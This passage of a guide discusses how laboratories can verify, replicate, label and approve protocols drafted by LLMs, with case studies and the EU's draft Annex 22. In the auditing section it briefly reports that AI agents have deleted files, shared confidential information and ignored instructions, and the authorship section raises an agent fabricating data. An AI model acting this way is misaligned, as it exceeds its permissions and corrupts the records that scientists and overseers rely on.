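Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, compared recipes by a human chemist with recipes by an LLM. The targets were known and unknown oxides in the Ruddlesden–Popper series, a large family in which layers of two simpler structures alternate. The team carried out each recipe in two parallel trials, using only the written description, and examined the products by X-ray diffraction. If the human and LLM recipes for a target both failed, the chemist and the LLM were given the results and wrote new recipes for a second round.

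| Targets | Human recipes: successful | LLM recipes: successful |
|---|---|---|
| Known, first round | 83% | 75% |
| Known, second round | 79% | 71% |
| Not previously reported, first round | 17% | 22% |
| Not previously reported, second round | 22% | 14% |

The standard errors were between 6 and 10 percentage points, so chance could explain any of the differences between human and LLM recipes.

The criteria for success were generous. For a known compound, the team only had to detect it in the product, so one nickel oxide, La<sub>3</sub>Ni<sub>2</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, counted as a success although it was not the main component. For an unreported target, evidence of any new compound was enough, even if it was not the intended one. These criteria suit a search for new materials, but the success rates are a poor measure of how often a reader would get a usable product.

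Running each recipe twice exposed a weakness in some of the texts, which offered alternative methods. In the second round, the LLM's recipe for Ba<sub>2</sub>CeO<sub>4</sub> gave several routes. One trial heated the solid ingredients together and succeeded, while the other used molten barium chloride as a solvent and failed. The LLM's recipes were generally more detailed than the human's but often listed alternatives, each of which needs to be tested as a separate protocol.

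In the first round, two trials that followed the human recipe for the same compound also gave different results. Bassen and colleagues suggest that small differences in furnace temperature, humidity or starting materials could be the cause, but they do not know. If they had run only one trial, they would have recorded a clear success or a clear failure.

A successful replication does not confirm every value in the text either. For BaCeO<sub>3</sub>, the human recipe called for heating under oxygen at no more than 1,000 °C, and the LLM's called for a final heating in air at 1,200 to 1,400 °C. Both gave the pure compound, because it forms easily over a wide range of conditions. An error of 200 °C in a protocol for this material could therefore go unnoticed through many successful replications, then cause problems when someone adapts the protocol to a more sensitive compound.

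An unwritten step even led to a discovery. After one experiment, the team cleaned a platinum crucible with hydrochloric acid as usual and let the acid evaporate, which left crystals of a platinum compound. The recipe did not mention the cleaning, so nobody following it would have obtained the crystals.

The six operators who made the samples worked in the developers' laboratory, and one of them, Bassen, had written the human recipes and prompted the LLM. Some runs may therefore have benefited from knowledge that was not in the text.

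### Repeats by the developers' own team

OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio reported in December 2025 that GPT-5 had improved a cloning procedure 79-fold, meaning that the same amount of DNA produced 79 times as many colonies with the correct sequence. The team tested 44 ways of joining the gene to the plasmid over five rounds, and 13 ways of getting the plasmid into bacteria in a single round. It measured each variant only once at this stage.

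The team then retested the eight best joining reactions over a wider range of DNA dilutions, and many of them showed smaller improvements than before. Choosing the best of many single measurements makes such a drop likely. Suppose 44 variants all work equally well, but each measurement has a random error of about 30%. The one with the highest measurement will appear roughly two-thirds better than the average, and most of that advantage will disappear on a second measurement. A protocol written from the first screen would therefore overstate the improvement.

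The variant that held up came from the fifth round and improved the result 2.6-fold in three independent validation experiments. It adds the proteins gp32, which untangles loose ends of DNA, and RecA, which helps matching ends pair up. The best change to the other part was simpler and gave a 36-fold improvement. The scientists spun down the bacteria, removed half of the liquid and resuspended the cells before adding the DNA, all at 4 °C. If the two gains multiplied, the combined improvement would be about 94-fold, so the combination was worth measuring.

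The validation also had good controls. The team sequenced the colonies to confirm that they contained the right DNA, and ran the new joining reaction without RecA, and again without either protein. Both versions did worse than the full reaction, so the changes in temperature and buffer alone are unlikely to explain the gain.

All of these repeats took place within the project, and OpenAI describes the improvements as specific to its cloning set-up. A robot also ran an early version of the protocol, with an LLM converting the plain English into robot actions. The developers had tuned this system for this type of cloning, so the run did not independently test the written text.

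OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes another of the company's projects, this one with Molecule.one, which involved a larger screen and a change of scale. The project studied Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that joins carbon to nitrogen and is useful for making medicines. The reaction usually gives poor yields when the nitrogen comes from a primary sulfonamide, a group found in many drugs. The LLM GPT-5.4 suggested adding mild oxidants such as TEMPO, and Molecule.one's automated laboratory tested the idea in 10,080 microlitre-scale reactions.

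The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Human chemists then repeated the comparison by hand at normal laboratory scale for 14 pairs of starting materials. The yield was higher for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight.

If TEMPO had no effect and each pair were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more increases out of 14 would occur only about 3% of the time. The repeats also make it unlikely that the improvement was an artefact of tiny volumes. But 14 pairs are a small sample, and the chemists who did the work belonged to the project. Four outside chemists reviewed the preprint, which is useful but not a replication. In June 2026, OpenAI named reproduction by independent laboratories as the next test.

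As in Molecule.one's later project with Gemini 4, the original plan would be a poor basis for a protocol because the chemists had corrected some of the experimental details. Most importantly, they avoided the solvent DMSO, which they feared would react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. They also guided the model's choice of ideas. sjastrzebski, who led Molecule.one's side of the project, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the system initially doubted that TEMPO would help and proposed it mainly to study how the reaction works.

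An outside laboratory should run each pair with and without TEMPO on the same day. Even under the improved conditions, most reactions in the screen yielded less than 30%, so a low yield alone would not contradict the finding.

### When the procedure works but the product is disputed

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the US, mixes and heats powders, measures the products by X-ray diffraction and uses software to identify them. In November 2023, its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Critics disputed what A-Lab had made, but few people doubted that its robots had carried out the procedures.

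Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the published diffraction patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. Their main objection concerns disorder. In many of the predicted crystals, two metals occupy separate, fixed positions, whereas in a disordered crystal the same metals share those positions at random. The two crystals can have the same chemical formula but are different materials, and chemists already knew many of the disordered ones.

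Take Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same type of structure and mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes almost linearly with the composition. The length of the repeating unit is 4.214 Å for magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å for nickel oxide and 4.203 Å for A-Lab's product. The share of magnesium in a random mixture with that spacing would be

(4.203 − 4.172) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.74

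This is close to the 75% in the formula. The pattern also lacks a peak near 21° that the ordered crystal would produce. The product therefore had the intended composition but appears to be a mixture of two known oxides. Another laboratory could follow the recipe exactly and get the same powder and pattern without making the predicted material.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 syntheses that A-Lab had classed as full successes:

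| Problem | Syntheses affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The calculated pattern fits the data too poorly to rely on | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

The critics did not have the raw data, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs, and they do not claim that their interpretations are definitive. For some compounds, X-ray diffraction may be unable to show which structure was made. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so a crystal in which they alternate produces nearly the same diffraction pattern as one in which they are mixed. A replication of such a synthesis would need a different method to confirm the product's identity.

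Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, responded in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he accepted a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not part of the dispute, called the approach interesting but said a knowledgeable person was still needed to work out what the laboratory had made.

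*Nature* published a correction, *Author Correction*, which *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) dates to January 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of the 40 reported successes. Diffraction alone could not settle the other four. They also removed a compound that had been in the platform's training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis.

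The correction concedes much of the argument about novelty but maintains that most of the syntheses succeeded. The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that A-Lab's developers count partly disordered versions of a target as successes. A-Lab also required the target to make up only half of the product by weight, whereas *Organic Syntheses* expects a purity of at least 97%.

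Di Gianluca and colleagues ran their own experiments rather than repeating A-Lab's recipes. They tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Only three formed a predicted ordered structure and were clearly new compounds. Another three formed a predicted structure, but two were already known and the third was closely related to a known compound. Ten more formed disordered versions. The success rate is 3 out of 34 or 16 out of 34, depending on what counts as success. The team found the earlier reports of some compounds only after making them, because the databases it had searched were incomplete.

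A replication plan should therefore name the exact structure it expects, the known materials that could be mistaken for it, and a measurement that can tell them apart. *Nature*'s readers might have had much less to dispute if A-Lab's criteria had included all three. According to Dairaghi, A-Lab's developers have since published a way to flag ambiguous diffraction results for a human expert.

As *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends, reports of automated work should also give separate figures for actions, valid experiments and claims that have passed fresh, independent confirmation. A laboratory can perform many more actions without confirming any more claims.

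### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication shows only that one operator, using one set of materials and one version of the text, did not meet the criteria. The cause may be an error or omission in the text, but it may also be an operator mistake, a different reagent, or a fluke in the original result.

Several follow-up tests can narrow this down, starting with the cheapest:

| Possible cause | How to test it |
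|---|---|
| A faulty measurement | Check the controls, then have each laboratory measure the other's product |
| An error by the operator | Compare the record of the new run with the protocol |
| A gap in the text | Go through the logged guesses with the developers and repeat the run with their answers |
| Different materials | Repeat the run with reagents from the developers' laboratory |
| A fluke or mistake in the original work | Have the developers repeat it, following only the text |

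The last test can also expose a gap in the text. If the developers fail when they do only what is written, they were probably doing something earlier that the text doesn't describe.

One failure should reduce confidence in a protocol, but not to zero. Suppose a laboratory thinks a protocol has a 70% chance of being sound. It expects a sound protocol to work for a new operator 80% of the time and an unsound one to work 10% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the protocol is sound is

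(0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 34%

After a second, independent failure, it falls to about 10%. The starting figures are guesses, but the calculation shows why a second attempt is worthwhile. Two failures with the same bad bottle of reagent would not be independent.

The meaning of a failed replication also depends on the size and consistency of the original effect. In the Chan–Lam project, 3 of the 14 pairs showed no improvement even for the project's own chemists, so an outside laboratory that tries one pair and sees no benefit learns very little. If it tries ten pairs and none improves, its result seriously conflicts with the original, and the two laboratories should exchange samples and reagents before either rewrites the protocol.

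## Deciding whether a protocol may be reused

After the checks, a laboratory has a corrected protocol, some lines that nobody could confirm, and perhaps a replication that only partly succeeded. It then has to decide who may use the protocol and for what. Approval is of little use unless it states a purpose, because a synthesis with an unconfirmed stirring speed may be fine for making another 0.2 g but not for making a kilogram.

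An unresolved difference between the written procedure and what was done in the lab rules out reuse if it affects a critical step. A harmless line can remain unconfirmed without preventing reuse. Deciding how much to check each protocol is harder, because few laboratories can fully audit every procedure.

### How deep to check

The expected loss from a bad protocol is roughly the chance of an error, times the loss from each failed run, times the number of runs the error spoils. The scheme below gives points for each of these. Adding the points crudely approximates multiplying the three quantities, and a laboratory should adjust the boundaries to its own work.

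| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The lab has used the procedure many times | A known method with a new material, scale or machine | Nobody outside the development team has run it |
| Cost of a failed run | Less than half a day's work | Several days' work or expensive material | Months of work, or samples that nobody can replace |
| Future use | One or two people, a few runs | A whole group, or dozens of runs | Other laboratories, or hundreds of runs |

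The total sets the depth:

- **0 or 1, light:** do the desk checks, compare the text with a trusted source and test the product quickly before use.
- **2 or 3, standard:** also reconcile every line that could change the result or harm someone, read the record in the other direction for missing steps, and have a colleague run the protocol from the text.
- **4 to 6, full:** reconcile every line, and have people outside the development team replicate the result.

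Hazard sets a minimum level of checking and is not part of the total, because a low cost or a small number of users does not make an injury acceptable. A procedure that could injure someone needs at least a standard check, and one that could kill or permanently harm someone needs a full check. Every AI-written protocol needs a hazard review before its first run, whatever its score.

**A routine buffer.** Suppose an LLM reformats a laboratory's recipe for phosphate-buffered saline, a salt solution for rinsing cells. The whole group uses it, which gives 1 point. The recipe is old, and a bad batch wastes only a litre of solution if someone notices in time, so the total stays at 1. The checker compares the four salts and their hydrates with the old recipe, and whoever makes the buffer measures its pH and conductivity. Both measurements are necessary. If the text listed 0.8 g of sodium chloride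 per litre instead of 8 g, the pH might look normal, but the conductivity would be far too low. Without these tests, the error could ruin several days of cell culture and the total would rise to 2, so a simple test of the product can replace a good deal of checking.

Suppose an LLM uses notes from three runs to write up a method for making a catalyst of platinum on a carbon support. Only the developers have made the catalyst (2 points), each batch takes a week (1 point), and two partner laboratories want the method (2 points). The total is 5, so the protocol needs a full check. The method also heats the material in hydrogen, and the finished powder can ignite solvent vapour. These hazards would rule out a light check even if the score were lower. One partner can do the replication, which is less extra work than it sounds because that laboratory already wanted to make the catalyst. It should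 measure the platinum content and test the new batch alongside a retained sample of the original. Until then, the developers can use the protocol themselves but should not send it to anyone else as an approved method.

Once a week, a robot will prepare 96 DNA samples overnight from irreplaceable tissue. The protocol scores 4 points: 2 for the consequences of failure, 1 for converting a known method to robot commands, and 1 for weekly use. The robot can repeat one mistake in all 96 samples, with no operator there to question an odd instruction or switch off a heater.

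The laboratory should therefore build up to the unattended run in stages. After a simulation, the robot can dispense coloured water. If each well of a 96-well plate should receive 20 µL, the plate should gain about 1.92 g, and the colour of each well shows whether the water is evenly distributed. The operator then deliberately removes a box of tips or loads the wrong plate to see whether the robot stops and sends an alert. The next run is supervised and uses cheap DNA, with controls that contain none. Someone outside the team then sets up another such run from the text alone. Keeping part of each real sample in the freezer is still wise during the first unattended runs. The approval should cover only the exact robot file that passed.

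### When an audit pays for itself

Suppose an audit costs A and catches a share c of consequential errors. If the protocol has a probability p of containing such an error, and an uncaught error spoils n runs at a cost of F each, the expected total cost is

A + p(1 − c)nF

In an invented example, a protocol has a 20% chance (p) of containing a consequential error, which would cost $2,000 (F) per run. A desk check costs $100 and catches 30% of consequential errors. A full audit, including the desk check, costs $600 and catches 70%. For a single run, the expected cost is $600 + 0.20 × 0.30 × $2,000 = $720 with the full audit and 0.20 × $2,000 = $400 with no check.

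| Runs an uncaught error would spoil | No check | Desk check | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | **$380** | $720 |
| 3 | $1,200 | **$940** | $960 |
| 4 | $1,600 | $1,220 | **$1,080** |
| 10 | $4,000 | $2,900 | **$1,800** |

At three runs, the full audit is much cheaper than no check, but the desk check is slightly cheaper still. At four runs, the full audit becomes the cheapest option. Comparing the full audit only with no check overstates its value, because the extra $500 it costs over the desk check has to be recovered through the additional 40% of errors it catches. For a single run, the full audit is cheaper than the desk check only if a failure costs more than $500 / (0.20 × 0.40) = $6,250.

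The number of spoiled runs, n, counts only the runs an error would ruin, not every use of the protocol. It is usually one for an error that stops the run and larger for a silent error, so n should be larger for a protocol whose errors would be hard to notice. A laboratory can estimate c by planting errors, as it would to measure an AI checker, and p from the errors it found in earlier protocols. The formula leaves out injuries, so the hazard review must cover them whatever the financial result.

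### The case against auditing everything

The table supports the objection that a full audit takes more time and money than it saves when the work is inexpensive, familiar and will be done only once. If a laboratory requires full audits anyway, people may rush them or stop disclosing that they used an LLM.

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, answer a similar objection to their proposals for human oversight at each stage of research. They argue that researchers should not sacrifice accountability, reproducibility and rigour for efficiency, and note that AI agents have deleted files, shared confidential information and ignored instructions. This is a good reason to supervise an agent that runs a research project, but it doesn't justify spending a day auditing a protocol for a salt solution. Resnik and colleagues also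 accept that some routine work may become highly automated, and they justify close oversight partly on the grounds that these agents are new.

A laboratory that never audits its low-risk protocols doesn't know how often they are wrong, so it can't justify skipping audits on the grounds that consequential errors are rare. It can give most of these protocols a light check and fully audit one in ten, chosen at random. If it audits 20 and finds no consequential errors, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same formula as for a series of successful replications, and higher if the audits miss some errors. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a protocol for making a buffer.

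For critical work, a person should write the procedure if properly checking an AI-generated draft would take longer than writing it by hand. Regulators are considering a related question for Annex 22, the EU's planned guidance on AI in drug manufacturing. *Good manufacturing practice*, the programme for a 2026 European Medicines Agency workshop, includes the question of whether safeguards for generative AI could become so burdensome that manufacturers should not use it for certain critical tasks.

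### What the label should contain

A reader who finds a protocol on a shared drive needs to know what the checks covered. The word "verified" is not enough, because it could refer to a spell-check or a replication in another country. Here is an invented label for the ZIF-8 synthesis:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, 3 June; replaces 2.0 |
| Approved use | Batches of about 0.2 g for gas-uptake measurements |
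| Checked against | Run A, 14–15 May: balance log, notebook, photographs, centrifuge memory and oven log |
| Still unconfirmed | Room temperature during the run; order of mixing (the chemist's recollection) |
| Replication | One run by a chemist from another group, from the text alone, with new reagents, at the original scale; met all criteria |
| Written by AI | First draft of every step, by an LLM (name, version and date), from the notebook |
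| Changed by people | Zinc salt, stirring time, washing, drying and yield |
| Responsible person | Name and contact details |

The "approved use" field prevents a common misunderstanding, since a successful replication at 0.2 g is little evidence that the protocol will work for a batch a hundred times larger. If every line has been confirmed, the entry for unconfirmed lines should be "none" rather than blank, so that a reader can tell a clean result from an unfinished form.

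The AI fields also save work at publication. Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, propose that authors disclose the name, version and provider of each generative AI tool, when they used it and for which tasks. A decision record kept during the work would supply these details, along with the reasons for individual choices. Branas and Levine count protocol development as an acceptable use, provided people remain responsible for it.

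Every change to the text needs a new version number, even the correction of an obvious typing error, because someone else may not find it obvious. A simple convention is to change the first number when the edit could affect the result (2.1 to 3.0) and the second when it only clarifies the wording (2.1 to 2.2). Each notebook entry should name the version the operator followed, so that the laboratory can later work out which results a faulty version affected.

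### What reopens the check

An approval applies to the conditions of the check. Some changes affect only a few lines, so they rarely require a complete new audit:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New supplier | Form, concentration and purity of the material; compare a small batch with a retained sample |
| New scale | Hazards, heating, mixing and vessel sizes; then a run at that scale |
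| New instrument | Settings, units and calibration; for a robot, a simulation and a run with water |
| AI revision | Every line against the last approved version, and everything that depends on a changed line |
| New site or group of users | Whether the text suits their equipment and training |
| Result outside the usual range | The record of that run, then any recent changes |

An LLM asked only to shorten a protocol may change the procedure in ways that are easy to miss, such as replacing "wash three times with methanol" with "wash with methanol". Ordinary document comparison software will highlight every altered character, so reviewers need not rely on the LLM's own summary of its changes.

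*Annex 22*, the 2025 consultation draft from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, contains a rule for AI models that a laboratory could also apply to protocols. Under this rule, manufacturers should document any change to the model, the system or the process around it, and assess whether to retest the model. They must justify any decision not to retest.

A change of site can cause errors that nobody sees in individual results. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company's AI tool that rated the risk of deviations from procedure. People approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. But a review of several months' ratings showed that one site had never received a high rating, even though some of its deviations should have. The tool had been trained on data from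 a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, so the tool did not find the words it associated with high risk. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. A laboratory with many AI-written protocols could likewise review its corrections every few months for recurring errors.

### Reaching people who hold the old version

Correcting a protocol on the shared drive leaves other copies unchanged. These may include printouts taped above benches, emails, notebook templates, robot files, students' theses and LLM prompts. Copies in prompts are particularly troublesome because they can reintroduce the error into new protocols.

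The responsible person should first withdraw the old version without deleting it, since people will need it to interpret earlier results. The next job is to find its users through the distribution list, download records and notebook entries that name the version. They then need a notice that tells them what was wrong and what to do about work they have already done. For the first draft of the ZIF-8 protocol, it might read:

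> Please stop using version 1.0. It leaves out heating under vacuum (120 °C for 12 h), gives 24 h of stirring instead of 1 h, and gives the wrong molar amount of zinc nitrate. Surface areas measured without the vacuum step are probably too low. Please make a new batch from version 2.1 before comparing your results with ours, and replace any copies of version 1.0 in templates or AI prompts. Please reply by Friday to confirm.

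Asking recipients to reply shows who has not seen the notice. If the error is dangerous, the responsible person should phone them the same day. Recipients also need to pass the notice on to anyone they gave the protocol to, because the original laboratory may not know about those copies.

If the protocol is in a published paper, the authors may also have to publish a correction or, if necessary, retract the paper. Resnik and colleagues include this among authors' responsibilities. A journal correction may not reach someone who downloaded the methods two years ago, so the direct notice is still needed. It helps to print a link to the current version on every page from the start and have operators check it before each run.

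### Who is answerable

According to Branas and Levine, journal policies generally bar AI systems from authorship, hold human authors fully responsible, and require authors to check AI output and disclose substantive generative use. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process* (2026) compared four publishers and found that all prohibited AI authorship but their other rules were not standardised, so authors have to read the policy of the particular journal.

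Resnik and colleagues justify the ban on AI authorship by arguing that current agents can cause errors but lack the understanding and motivation to be morally responsible for them. The people who use an agent are therefore responsible for overseeing it, disclosing what it contributed, and answering for the work after publication. For a protocol, disclosure would include whether the agent designed the experiment, carried it out, or both. Resnik and colleagues recommend placing this information prominently, for example in the methods section.

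Resnik and colleagues' most contested proposal is that if an agent fabricates data, the human scientist should be held responsible. They acknowledge that a senior scientist is not usually held fully responsible for a student's misconduct. But an AI agent, unlike a student, cannot be held responsible, so if the scientist isn't, nobody is. US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, and Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output. They also note that such a case would be unprecedented and that institutions need guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness. A dated record of the checks would help show whether a scientist missed an error while checking or did not check at all.

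In a large team, the person who signs the paper may know little about the bench work. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (2026) recommends that all authors answer for their own contributions, and that at least some make sure the team investigates and resolves questions about any part of the work, including parts they did not do. Journal policies do not cover a protocol that never leaves the laboratory, so its label needs to name a person who answers for it.

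### Annex 22

Drug manufacturers in the EU follow a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), and a proposed addition, Annex 22, would cover AI. The consultation draft says that manufacturers should not use LLMs in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They may use LLMs for other tasks if qualified staff are responsible for making sure the output is suitable. Writing the production procedure for a medicine would probably count as a critical application, since an error could directly affect the product, but drafting training slides probably would not.

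The ban may be dropped. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's meeting notes (EMA, 2026). Industry asked for LLMs to be allowed in critical work under a risk-based framework, according to the same notes. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that regulators had finished reviewing the comments by April, and that many respondents opposed a categorical ban. EMA then held its expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July to consider whether safeguards could make such uses acceptable.

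EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the final text of Annex 22 to the European Commission. On 4 November, Bhandari described the annex as still a consultation draft whose wording could change. Manufacturers should therefore check its status before relying on any clause.

The draft does not cover university laboratories, but one of its requirements would suit any laboratory that wants to replace a human checker with an AI model. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the laboratory first has to measure how many errors its human checkers catch.
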